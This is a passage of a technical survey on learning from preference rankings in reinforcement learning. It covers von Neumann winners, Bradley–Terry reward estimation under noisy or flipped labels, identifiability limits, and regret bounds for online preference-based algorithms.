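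- The preferences form a total preorder, which means that the ranker can compare any two distributions and that the preferences are transitive.
- The preferences are consistent. If B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third distribution C, in the same proportions, leaves the mixture with B at least as good as the mixture with A.

The proof works backwards from the last step, choosing after each history the action whose resulting distribution the ranker prefers most. Consistency ensures that improving what happens after one observation also improves the mixture over everything the agent might observe. The resulting policy can be deterministic.

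Transitivity alone does not guarantee that a best policy exists. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove this with a counterexample that amounts to a two-step game. In each step, an agent chooses whether to press a button, then sees a fair coin land heads or tails. The ranker scores a distribution over trajectories by its expected number of presses, with a positive sign if every trajectory begins with no press and then heads, and a negative sign otherwise. Because every distribution has a score, the ranking has no cycles. At the start, no policy can guarantee heads, so presses lower the score and the best plan is never to press. Once the agent has waited and seen heads, however, presses raise the score and it should press, so no policy is best at both points.

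In the paper, an optimal policy must be the best choice after every history that can occur, and no policy in this game satisfies that. Never pressing is the best policy as judged from the start, but plans made at different moments conflict. A ranker who violates consistency can cause this conflict even when the rankings contain no cycle.

By a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern, a reward function can express the ranker's goal only if the ranker meets not only these two conditions but also a stronger, two-way form of consistency and a continuity condition. For example, a ranker might judge safe policies by expected distance and rank any policy that risks injury below all the safe ones, with greater risk ranked lower. No reward function expresses this goal exactly, but the ranker meets the two conditions, so an optimal policy exists.

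Win rates don't meet the theorem's conditions. If one policy counts as better than another whenever it wins at least half of the comparisons, the relation isn't transitive, as the table of policies A, B and C shows. The theorem is therefore about the ranker's goal, and it doesn't guarantee that labels on single trajectories reveal that goal. Skalse and colleagues show that if the ranker judges by expected return, preferences between distributions reveal enough to find the best policy, but few people could compare two distributions by eye.

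The guarantee also assumes that the policy can use the whole history. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent that sees only a summary of the history can still be optimal if and only if, at each step, all histories with the same summary share a best action.

### Rankers with cyclic preferences

A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member ranks consistently. Suppose one annotator ranks three trajectories A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. A randomly chosen annotator then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 2/3.

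The usual substitute for a best policy is the von Neumann winner, a policy that may choose at random and that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

For the three annotators, the von Neumann winner chooses each trajectory with probability 1/3. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a von Neumann winner always exists, by von Neumann's minimax theorem. Two players who both use it are in a Nash equilibrium, since neither can raise their win rate by switching policy. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the von Neumann winner. Social choice theorists have known the idea as the maximal lottery since the 1960s, and Wang and colleagues cite a proof that it is the only rule that satisfies two of their field's standard consistency requirements.

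The von Neumann winner is the wrong target if the ranker judges trajectories by an underlying return and outcomes are random. In the cyclic example from Xu and colleagues, it plays policy A with probability 0.24, B with 0.05 and C with 0.71. Its expected return is 0.265, while always playing C gives 0.30. In their two-policy example, the safe policy is the von Neumann winner under an error-free ranker, but it earns only a tenth of the achievable return. Wang and colleagues point out that finding the von Neumann winner and maximizing expected return coincide when transitions are deterministic, because a policy can then produce the best trajectory every time.

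*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) proposes asking about each criterion separately. A policy that at least ties every opponent on every criterion may not exist, so the paper defines the Blackwell winner as the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate p across all opponents and criteria. If one driving policy always wins on speed and another always wins on safety, the best mixture uses each half the time and guarantees only p = 1/4. In a user study with simulated driving, people still preferred the Blackwell winner overall to the von Neumann winner. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning language models and also allows preference cycles within each criterion.

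### Finding a von Neumann winner

Researchers usually measure an algorithm's progress on this problem by the duality gap. For a single policy π played against itself, the gap equals 2·max P(π′ ≻ π) − 1, where the maximum is over all opponents π′. If the gap is ε, no opponent beats π in more than a fraction (1 + ε)/2 of comparisons.

Xu and colleagues did not pursue the von Neumann winner in 2020 because finding it usually involves searching over exponentially many policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and colleagues with first studying it for trajectories, but Wang and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm, published in 2022 by Xiaoyu Chen, Han Zhong and others. That algorithm needs little data but too much computation, even when there are few states.

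Wang and colleagues turn the problem into a game between two learners, each acting in its own copy of the environment. The ranker compares their trajectories, and the learner whose trajectory wins gets a reward of 1 while the other gets 0. If the ranking depends only on the final states, such as how clean a kitchen ends up, each learner can run a standard algorithm for decision problems whose rewards change arbitrarily from episode to episode. If that algorithm's regret after K episodes, measured against the best fixed policy in hindsight, is at most βK^(1−q), then K = (4β/ε)^(1/q) episodes give a policy with a duality gap of at most ε, with high probability. This holds because if neither learner could have done much better with any fixed policy, no policy can beat their average play by much.

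For S states, A actions and H steps, the method needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes and the same number of labels. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, this is 80 billion of each before constants and logarithms, so the bound is useful for showing how the requirement scales but not as a practical budget. If the environment is linear in d features of the states, the bound grows to d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, and halving ε multiplies it by 128. In the same paper's bounds for rankers with a known link function, the number of labels is multiplied by the square of a curvature constant κ. That constant does not appear here because the learner never has to invert a link function.

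When rankers judge whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues assume that the learner starts with a class of candidate preference functions and a class of environment models that contain the true ones. If both classes are simple enough, the duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. The theorem bounds the amount of data needed, not the computing time. They leave open whether finding a von Neumann winner can be reduced to an ordinary problem with one learner.

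Most later work concerns language models, where a trajectory is a single answer to a prompt. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* fits a model of the probability that one answer beats another and then looks for an equilibrium. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) seeks the same equilibrium without a reward model, and scores each answer by its probability of beating the current policy's own answers.

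Self-play of this kind can cycle. When two copies of a learner play rock-paper-scissors and each shifts towards what would have beaten the other, they can keep circling through the three moves. Their average play approaches the equilibrium, but the current policy never settles. A large neural network can't easily be averaged over its training history, so a guarantee for the last policy is more useful. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) notes that such a guarantee requires careful, conservative updates. A common remedy is to penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. The penalised game has exactly one solution, but this solution differs from the von Neumann winner, and the difference grows with the penalty.

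In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtain last-policy convergence without the penalty. They analyse optimistic multiplicative weights, an update that shifts probability towards options with high win rates and extrapolates from the latest change in the opponent's play. After an initial phase, the duality gap shrinks by a constant factor per round. The speed depends on the game, and the guarantee requires an equilibrium that gives every option a positive probability. The cycle of policies A, B and C meets this condition. Adding a policy that always earns 0 violates it, because that policy's equilibrium probability is zero. The condition seems hard to satisfy with language models, because most possible answers are nonsense.

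Some regret bounds for penalised games depend exponentially on the strength of the penalty. According to *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), an earlier method avoids this and has regret proportional to √T, but it needs an explicit preference model and a subroutine that solves the game exactly. The paper's own method needs neither, because it trains an adversarial policy to explore the answers that would beat the current one.

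In principle, flip noise does little damage to any of these methods, because it multiplies all win margins by 1 − 2f. This leaves the von Neumann winner unchanged and shrinks the measured duality gap by the same factor. A learner whose label requirement grows as 1/ε² therefore needs 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to reach the same true gap, which is about 1.6 times as many at f = 0.1 and 25 times as many at f = 0.4. But errors that depend on the trajectories can change the von Neumann winner. In the cycle of Xu and colleagues, A beats C in only 52% of comparisons, so a ranker who wrongly switches just over 2% of that pair's labels from A to C makes C a Condorcet winner.

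## Estimating the reward from noisy rankings

When a ranker does judge trajectories by a return, the learner can try to recover that return from the labels. The standard method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the observed labels most probable. Most of the theory covers rewards that are linear in known features. Each trajectory τ has a vector φ(τ) of d features, and its return is θ*·φ(τ), the sum of the features weighted by an unknown vector θ*. For the walking robot, the features can be the numbers of successful short and long steps, and the true weights are then (1, 2).

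*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) allows trajectory features that are not sums over steps, such as whether the robot ends the episode upright. The best policy may then have to depend on the whole history.

### Fitting the weights

With the temperature set to 1, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each label i, subtract the feature lists of the two trajectories: xᵢ = φ(Aᵢ) − φ(Bᵢ). Set yᵢ = 1 if the ranker preferred A and yᵢ = 0 otherwise.
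2. For a candidate θ, predict that the ranker prefers A with probability σ(θ·xᵢ).
3. Compute the log loss, L(θ) = −Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(θ·xᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(θ·xᵢ))].
4. Adjust θ until the gradient, Σᵢ (σ(θ·xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢ, is zero.

The loss is convex, so any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. When the ranker compares three long steps with three short ones, the feature difference is (−3, 3), and at the true weights the model gives the long steps a 95% chance of being ranked higher. A label that disagrees with this prediction adds 3.05 to the loss, compared with 0.05 for one that agrees, and contributes 20 times as much to the gradient, so a few wrong labels on obvious pairs can badly distort the estimate.

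With few labels, the best fit may not exist. If the ranker puts the robot's four walks in the correct order, the loss is 0.55 at the true weights and 0.15 at twice those weights, and it keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow. To prevent this, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (*Modelling rankings in R*, 2018) add artificial comparisons with a hypothetical item. Every item then has some wins and some losses, which keeps the estimates finite and pulls them towards equal values. Pacchiano and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to the squared length of θ from the log-likelihood, then project the resulting estimate onto the set of weights no longer than a known bound W.

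### How the error shrinks

The accuracy of the fit depends on the matrix of feature differences,

Σ = (x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₙxₙᵀ)/n.

For the robot's six pairs, its rows are (4, −2) and (−2, 4.5). The weighted error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ from the first section is the root-mean-square error in predicted return differences over the pairs the ranker compared.

The argument for the error bound has three parts. First, at the true weights the gradient is a sum of n random terms that average zero, so it grows only like √n. Second, the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least n/κ times Σ, because each label contributes curvature σ′(θ·xᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ and σ′ is never below 1/κ. Third, the minimum lies where the curvature times the distance from θ* balances the random gradient. This gives the bound from the first section, with κ written out. With probability at least 1 − δ,

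‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C·κ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

Zhu and colleagues prove this bound for a dataset whose pairs do not depend on the labels. A learner that chooses each comparison after seeing earlier labels needs a guarantee that holds at every round at once. Pacchiano and colleagues use the region

‖θ − θ̂ₜ‖_V ≤ 2κβₜ, with V = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where λ is the strength of the penalty, I is the identity matrix, and βₜ grows roughly like √(d log t). With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in this region in every round. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that many comparisons have measured and wide in the others. For any pair with feature difference x, the predicted return difference is then off by at most 2κβₜ·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

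In the robot's case, the learner finds the best policy if the estimated weight of a long step is between about 1.78 and 2.37 times that of a short one. By the standard large-sample formula, estimating this ratio to within 0.22 with 95% confidence takes about 260 independent labels of each of the six pairs, or roughly 1,500 in total. This example has only two weights, and the required number of labels grows in proportion to d.

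### What the labels cannot determine

Rankings cannot determine two features of the reward, however many labels are collected. The first is a constant added to the reward of every step. Zhu and colleagues fix this constant by requiring the weights to sum to zero, which is natural when every item has its own weight. The robot's true weights (1, 2) would violate this constraint, but it is unnecessary there because falls fix the zero point of the reward. Even with one weight per item, the constraint is enough only if comparisons connect all the items. If the ranker compares walks only with walks and hops only with hops, each group has its own unknown constant.

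Adding a constant to every reward is harmless if all episodes have the same length. Suppose instead that the ranker judges clips of equal length, but the robot can end an episode early by sitting down. Rewards of 0 for no progress, 1 for a short step and 2 for a long one fit the labels exactly as well as −3, −2 and −1. Under the second set, the learned policy would sit down, because sitting down immediately scores −3 and the best way of walking scores about −3.5, even if a fall also ends the episode.

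The second hidden quantity is the reward's scale, which can't be separated from an unknown temperature c using the labels alone. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, handle this by limiting the weights to a length of at most 1 and describing the ranker's noise with a separate parameter. The scale doesn't affect which policy has the highest expected return, but it matters once the learner adds a term in fixed units, such as a penalty for energy use or for leaving a reference policy. If the ranker's temperature doubles, the estimated reward halves, so the same penalty counts twice as much relative to the reward.

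### Why near-certain comparisons carry little information

For the logistic link, 1/σ′(g) = e^g + 2 + e^(−g), where g is the return difference. This is about 150 at g = 5 and about 22,000 at g = 10. If the ranker labels one pair n times, the estimate of g has a standard error of about √((1/σ′(g))/n). A standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 labels when g = 1, 600 when g = 5, and 88,000 when g = 10. Larger differences take more labels because the ranker's errors, which are needed to estimate g, become rarer.

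The same effect occurs with the robot on a smaller scale. A trajectory of three long steps has three more long steps than either an immediate fall or a trajectory of three short steps. But comparing it with the fall gives about 18 times less information, because the returns differ by 6 instead of 3.

A learner that chooses which trajectories to compare can avoid most of these labels by using intermediate trajectories. Four pairs that each differ by 2.5 span a difference of 10, and reaching the same standard error of 0.5 takes about 900 labels in total. The ideal difference for measuring scale is about 2.4, where the ranker is right 92% of the time.

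The theorems usually replace these details with the largest value, κ. This is pessimistic in two ways. A few near-certain pairs determine κ for the whole dataset, even if most pairs are informative. The bound also multiplies the error by κ, while the large-sample formula implies a factor of at most √κ. For κ = 22,000, the bound requires 22,000 times as many labels as that formula does.

κ grows exponentially with episode length, because return differences add up over steps. The robot's largest difference is 6 over three steps, so κ is about 400. Over ten steps, the largest difference would be 20 and κ about 500 million. In their results for pairs, Zhu and colleagues and Pacchiano and colleagues both compute κ from the largest return of a single trajectory. Two returns can differ by twice that amount, which roughly squares κ.

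Predictions are also fragile when some comparisons are nearly certain. Suppose B is 7 below C, and the ranker prefers A to B 99.9% of the time. The logistic model then predicts that A beats C in 48% of comparisons. If the ranker instead prefers A to B 99.99% of the time, that prediction rises to 90%. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) cites a proof by Xu and Kankanhalli that the Plackett–Luce model for whole rankings is less sensitive to such changes than the pairwise model, although both become fragile.

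### Whole rankings or separate pairs

The learner can fit a ranking as a whole, by maximising its Plackett–Luce probability, or split it into pairs and fit them as if they were independent. The pairwise fit still converges to the true weights, because each pair on its own follows the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the expected gradient zero at the true weights. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) therefore describes the pairwise fit as a moment estimator.

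The dependence between the pairs affects the precision of the estimate. If all K trajectories have equal returns, the large-sample variances have simple formulas. The table gives the number of independent pairwise labels that are as informative as one ranking, and the factor by which error bars are too narrow if the learner treats the pairs from a ranking as independent.

| Trajectories ranked | Implied pairs | Worth, fitted whole | Worth, fitted as pairs | Error bars too narrow by |
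|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.43 | 5.00 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 45 | 14.1 | 12.3 | 1.91 |

A ranking of ten trajectories contains 45 pairs but is therefore worth only about 14 pairwise labels. Splitting the ranking into pairs loses about 13% of that information, and fitting the whole ranking is never more than a third better than splitting it, however long the ranking. *Human-in-the-loop (2022)* studies feedback in which the ranker gives a separate random label for each pair among n trajectories. If those labels are independent, ten trajectories provide the full information of 45 labels, but the ranker has to make 45 judgements.

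Zhu and colleagues compared the two fits in simulation, with three random features and between 10 and 500 rankings. The whole-ranking fit had the smaller error, and the gap was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four, consistent with the formulas for equal returns. Their finite-sample bound is nevertheless larger for whole rankings, with an extra factor of K² that they attribute to a loose proof. They treat K as small in any case, since people struggle to rank more than about seven items.

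Splitting a ranking into pairs is safe only if the ranking is complete. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation (2016)* explains that if the ranker gives only a partial order, fitting all the implied pairs can leave an error that remains even with infinite data. Suppose the ranker picks the best two of four trajectories without ordering them. One trajectory has a return of log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the others have 0, so it should beat each of them four times as often as it loses. But in the pairs implied by the ranker's choices, it wins six times as often as it loses, and its estimated return converges to log 6 ≈ 1.79. This happens because whether a pair appears in the data depends on its outcome.

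Evidence from trained policies is weaker. Katkuri and colleagues asked a vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They fitted a neural reward model to such rankings, either whole or split into pairs, and trained policies on the learned reward, with five runs per setting on each of three tasks. Averaged over the nine combinations of task and ranking length, the final success rate was 52% with whole rankings and 54% with split pairs. The largest difference was on a button-pressing task, where the success rate was 26% with whole rankings and 7% with split pairs, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Standard errors were often between 10 and 20 percentage points, so the experiment could not have detected an advantage of the size shown in the table.

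With the same number of queries, longer rankings also did no better than single pairs in this experiment, although each ranking implied three to ten pairs. Single pairs gave an average success rate of 55%. Policies trained on the true reward averaged 91%, so something other than the number of comparisons probably limited the learned rewards.

Choosing what to rank may matter more than choosing how to fit the reward. In *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) select the groups of K items that maximize the determinant of the information matrix, which makes the confidence ellipsoid small. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 items from 100, so their algorithm searches only a random sample of the groups at each step. Palan and colleagues get more information from each query by asking for a full ranking of three trajectories, because picking only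 the best one doesn't show how the ranker orders the other two.

### Flips that the model leaves out

Everything so far assumes that the ranker follows the model. Suppose the ranker follows the logistic link with c = 1, but 20% of the labels are reversed and the learner doesn't know it. Three trajectories have returns of 1.5, 2 and 4, and the ranker compares each with a baseline of return 0 an unlimited number of times. The learner fits a separate return for each trajectory.

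| True return | Win rate without flips | Win rate with 20% flips | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.691 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.728 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.789 | 1.32 |

The estimates keep the right order, but they compress large returns much more than small ones. No trajectory can win more than 80% of the time, so no estimate can exceed log 4 ≈ 1.39.

The squeeze can change the chosen policy when outcomes are random. Suppose one policy produces the trajectory of return 4 or the baseline with equal probability, and another always produces the trajectory of return 1.5. The first has the higher expected return (2 versus 1.5) but the lower estimated value (0.66 versus 0.80). The learner therefore picks the worse policy, and more labels only increase its confidence in that choice. In this example, the learner makes this mistake once the flip rate exceeds about 5.6%.

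The bias also depends on which pairs the ranker compares. If the ranker compares all six pairs among the four trajectories equally often, the best logistic fit gives about 0.65, 0.88 and 1.69. The gamble then scores 0.84 and correctly beats the certain 1.5. Comparisons between good trajectories show that they differ by more than comparisons with the baseline suggest. When the model is wrong, the estimate converges to the returns that best match the observed win rates on average over the pairs in the data, so its limit can change with the choice of pairs.

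If the learner knows the flip rate f, it can replace σ in the log loss with f + (1 − 2f)σ. In the example, the corrected probability is (0.691 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.818, which gives the true return of 1.5. The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Estimating the return of 4 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 230 labels from a ranker who never flips and about 5,900 from one who flips 20% of the time. The corrected loss on any one label is at most log(1/f), which limits that label's influence but makes the loss non-convex. Robust losses for neural networks build on similar ideas.

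An approximate value of the flip rate f may not be good enough. If the learner assumes 15% in the example, it still chooses the wrong policy. If it assumes 22%, no trajectory should win more than 78% of the time, so the observed 79% makes the reward estimate infinite. The learner could measure f by including pairs with an indisputable answer, but it takes about 400 of them to estimate a rate of 20% to within four percentage points. Trimmed likelihood, which discards the labels that fit worst, doesn't need f and is one of the methods for corrupted data.

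### A wrong link or the wrong features

A wrong link function causes the same kind of error as flips, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose the ranker follows the probit link with c = 1.7, which nearly matches the logistic curve for close pairs. A logistic fit to unlimited comparisons with the baseline estimates true returns of 2, 4 and 6 as about 2.00, 4.67 and 8.48. The fit stretches large returns because the probit ranker misranks obvious pairs less often than a logistic ranker would. The learner then overvalues gambles. For example, an equal chance of 6 or 0 is worth 3 but scores 4.24, which beats the 3.90 scored by a guaranteed 3.5.

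If the true return is linear in the features, and the feature differences between compared trajectories are normally distributed with mean zero, the fitted weights θ̂ converge to a multiple of the true weights θ*, even with flipped rankings or the wrong link function. For a feature difference x with covariance matrix S, the average of h(θ·x)x is Sθ times the average of h′(θ·x), for any smooth function h. Setting the average gradient to zero therefore makes Sθ̂ a multiple of Sθ*, whatever function of the return difference the ranker's probabilities follow. Flips shrink the weights but keep their proportions, so the best policy does not change. The tables above are at the opposite extreme, since each trajectory had its own weight. Real feature differences probably lie in between.

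A more basic problem arises when the reward class doesn't contain the true reward. Suppose the learner counts only the robot's successful steps, whether long or short. Three long steps and three short steps then have a feature difference of zero, so labels on this pair have no effect on the fit. The learner learns a positive reward for successful steps and always chooses the short step, because it never fails. The robot walks 3 metres instead of 3.63, however many labels the learner gets.

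The model predicts that the ranker is indifferent between the two walks, but the ranker prefers the long one 95% of the time. Comparing predicted and observed win rates on groups of similar pairs would reveal this kind of misspecification, though the average loss might look acceptable. Adding features helps if they include the missing one, but the error bound grows with √d. Zhu and colleagues also note that their bounds assume fixed features, whereas training a neural network changes the features as it fits the labels.

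### How reward gains grow with noisy labels

The bounds above concern the error of the estimate. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) instead study how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons, in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. As with language models, the policy in their setting gives one response to each prompt. It must stay within a distance D of a reference policy, measured by KL divergence. Without this limit, a policy tends to exploit errors in the reward estimate, and its true reward eventually falls.

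Their theorem for noisy labels assumes that the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with temperature c. Then no policy can gain more than

s·√(2·min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

over the average response. If p√(2M) is at least 4, there is also a choice of pairs, reference policy and reward estimate for which the gain is at least a constant times s·√(min{D, log(p√(2M))}). The constant depends only on c/s.

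The upper bound holds because the labels contain no information about responses that never appear in a comparison. At most 2M responses appear, and about 2pM of them suit the prompt, so the policy can do no better than the best of that many normal draws. With M = 300,000 and p = 1%, the limit is about 4.2 standard deviations. For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair once, and score each response by its share of wins. Errors average out because each response is in many comparisons.

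In the limit of unlimited data and a growing D, the guaranteed gain has the same leading constant as with error-free labels. But if c is 1.5 times s, the proof's bound on the reward lost to noise falls below one standard deviation only at around 10³⁹ comparisons. With fewer labels, the theorem guarantees growth at the right rate but with a very small constant. The reward estimate in the proof is the average reward given the labels, not a maximum-likelihood fit. Computing this average requires knowing the noise model.

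The section therefore relies mostly on its experiment. A reward model with 70 billion parameters ranked the responses, and its scores served as the true reward. Aouad and colleagues sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed 300,000 pairs. For the noisy version, they drew each label from the Bradley–Terry model with c = 1, which changed 33.6% of the labels. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For 128 new prompts, they picked the response with the highest estimated reward from up to 8,192 candidates and recorded the largest gain in true reward across all numbers of candidates. They also tested a second method, which reweights the candidates by their estimated reward.

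As predicted, the gain grew approximately linearly in √(log M) even with noise. This relationship explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation in the noisy runs, compared with 97.0% to 99.2% without noise, while growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), raising it 10% above its value at 300,000 comparisons takes about 14 times as many comparisons.

The evidence for the exact formula under noise is weaker. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, log M fitted the noisy results as well as √(log M) did. Aouad and colleagues ran the noisy version on models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, but not on the 4-billion-parameter model. These figures describe the shape of the curve, not its height, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward. The noisy labels also came from the logistic curve that the training loss assumes.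 If 33.6% of labels were instead reversed at a constant rate, obvious pairs would be mislabeled as often as close ones, and the logistic loss would fit the wrong model.

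## Online algorithms that converge to the best policy

An online learner chooses which policies to run, so it can collect rankings where an error in its reward estimate would lead it to choose a worse policy. Several algorithms provably reach the best policy this way. They differ mainly in the kind of ranker they assume and how much computation they need.

### Why regret grows like √T

In each round, the learner runs two policies and receives one label. Most of these guarantees have regret growing in proportion to √T over T rounds. The average regret per round therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

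The argument is easiest to follow in the analysis by Pacchiano and colleagues. Returns are linear in d known features, and φ(π) is the average feature vector of policy π's trajectories. The learner keeps the weight estimate and the matrix V of compared feature differences described earlier. With high probability, it then knows the difference in expected return between any two policies to within

γ·‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_(V⁻¹),

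where γ is the radius of the confidence region. This uncertainty is small only along differences that earlier comparisons have covered. Each round has three steps:

1. Keep as candidates all policies that no other policy beats by more than the uncertainty. The best policy π* stays in this set.
2. Run the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Add their feature difference to V and update the estimate with the new label.

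Neither policy in step 2 can be much worse than π*. The estimated value of π₁ is below that of π* by at most the uncertainty of the pair, γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖_(V⁻¹), and the estimated gap may be wrong by up to the same amount. The loss from running π₁ is therefore at most 2γ‖φ(π*) − φ(π₁)‖_(V⁻¹). Because the learner ran the most uncertain pair, this is at most 2γ‖φ(π₁) − φ(π₂)‖_(V⁻¹), and the same bound holds for π₂.

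Running a pair also reduces the uncertainty about that pair. By a standard lemma, the squares of these norms add up to at most about 2d log T over all rounds, so the norms add up to at most √(2dT log T). Since γ is about κ√(d log T), the regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithms. With a single feature, for example, the uncertainty after n comparisons is about 1/√n, and 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is about 2√T.

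Learning from comparisons is harder than learning from observed returns because regret includes the losses from both trajectories, while the label depends only on the difference between them. Suppose both of the robot's walks begin with a hop that loses half a metre. Regret counts that loss twice, but the label gives no information about the hop. Novoseller and colleagues found that this mismatch kept them from reusing the standard proofs for linear rewards. The candidate rule avoids this problem because, if even the most uncertain pair of candidates is nearly identical, every candidate is close to π* and the learner loses little by running any of them.

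The factor d√T is close to the best possible, since Pacchiano and colleagues cite a matching lower bound for linear problems with a single decision per episode. That bound doesn't contain κ, so it doesn't show how much of the dependence on κ is necessary.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

Dueling Posterior Sampling (Novoseller et al., 2019) explores by sampling from its posterior instead of keeping a candidate set. To update its posterior over rewards, it codes each label as +1/2 or −1/2 and fits the rewards of all state–action pairs by regularised linear regression, treating the label as a noisy measurement of the difference in return. This is correct only for a linear link, where the average label is proportional to that difference. The theorem also requires finitely many states and actions. The policies may depend on the step but not on the earlier history.

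The proof of the rate uses the information ratio, which is the squared expected loss of a policy in one round divided by the information gained about which policy is best. When the environment's dynamics are known, this ratio never exceeds SA/2, for S states and A actions. There are at most A^(Sh) deterministic policies for episodes of h steps, so finding out which is best takes at most Sh log A units of information. Combining the two gives an asymptotic regret of

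S√(2AT log A),

where T counts steps in the environment instead of rounds. The regret is Bayesian, meaning that it is an average over the learner's prior beliefs, and the theorem holds with probability 1 − δ.

For six states and two actions, this rate is about 10√T, in units where two returns differ by at most 1/2. A learner that always ran the worst policies would lose at most 1 per comparison. With 20-step episodes, the rate therefore falls below that learner's maximum total loss only after about 4,000 comparisons.

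The weak point of this result is that the rate is only asymptotic. The proof requires the environment model to have converged, and it doesn't specify how many rounds must pass before the rate applies. Novoseller and colleagues expect this to matter little, because the learner observes transitions directly and should learn them much faster than rewards. Xu and colleagues object that convergence could take a number of steps exponential in the episode length, and that sampling is so slow that the method only works with a few states.

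Novoseller and colleagues tested the algorithm in three simulated environments, with 100 runs of each method:

- RiverSwim has six states in a row and two actions. One action earns a small reward that the learner finds quickly. The best policy always chooses the other action, which leads to a distant and much larger reward.
- The random environments have 10 states and 5 actions, with randomly drawn transitions and rewards.
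- In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and it loses 1 point per step for up to 500 steps.

In each environment, four scripted rankers followed the logistic model, with c = 0.001, 1, 2 or 10 in the first two environments and 0.001, 10, 20 or 100 in Mountain Car, where returns vary more. A fifth, noisier ranker used a linear link. The algorithm clearly beat an earlier preference-based method and came close to a version of posterior sampling that uses the numerical rewards. These results are mild evidence of robustness, since the algorithm's linear model was wrong for most of the rankers. Replacing the linear regression with Gaussian processes often gave the best results, but there is no full regret proof for that version.

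In RiverSwim, most versions of the algorithm did best with c = 1 rather than with the nearly error-free ranker at c = 0.001. Novoseller and colleagues explain that the least noisy labels make it harder to escape the local optimum, a small reward that is easy to reach.

The likely mechanism is the one that made the risky policy lose to the safe one under accurate comparisons. Suppose the easy policy earns 0.1 per episode, while trying for the distant reward earns 3 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. An error-free ranker prefers the easy policy in 90% of comparisons, although the attempt earns three times as much on average. At c = 1, the ranker chooses almost at random between returns of 0.1 and 0 but still prefers 3 to 0.1 about 95% of the time. The attempt then wins 52% of comparisons, so most labels favour the better policy.

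### Policy search with dueling bandits

In 2020, Xu and colleagues gave the first finite sample counts, for a method that doesn't estimate a reward. It builds on a dueling bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks two options from a list, observes which one wins, and eventually returns an option that loses to no other by more than a chosen margin.

Preference-based Policy Search (PPS) uses a simulator that can start from any state and works backwards from the last step. At each state, it searches for the best available action. To compare two actions, it takes each one once, follows the policy already found for the later steps, and has the ranker compare the two partial trajectories. It then fixes the winning action for that state and moves on.

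The guarantee needs the proportional margin property, by which a policy's win margin is at least C₀ times its advantage in expected return. To come within ε of the best policy, the algorithm may lose only ε/H at each of the H steps, so each dueling bandit must find the best action to within a margin of C₀ε/H. If strong stochastic transitivity also holds, a known bandit algorithm does this with a number of comparisons proportional to A/(C₀ε/H)². Over all states, this gives on the order of

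H²SA·log(S/δ)/ε²

comparisons and H times as many simulator steps. The lower bound is SA/ε² comparisons. With 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ε equal to a tenth of the largest possible return, the formulas give 40 million and 100,000 comparisons before constants and logarithms. The whole gap is the factor H² = 400.

Without a simulator, the learner has to find its way to each state first. Preference-based Exploration and Policy Search (PEPS) invents a reward of 1 for arriving at the state in question and lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximise it. Every two arrivals allow one comparison. Xu and colleagues give two versions:

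- If each dueling bandit stops once it reaches a preset accuracy, the number of comparisons stays at H²SA/ε², and the number of environment steps is of order H³S²A/ε³ + S⁴AH³/ε.
- If the bandits keep running until the budget is used up, the comparisons rise to HS²A/ε², and the steps fall to H²S²A/ε² + S⁴AH³/ε. This version also needs the stochastic triangle inequality.

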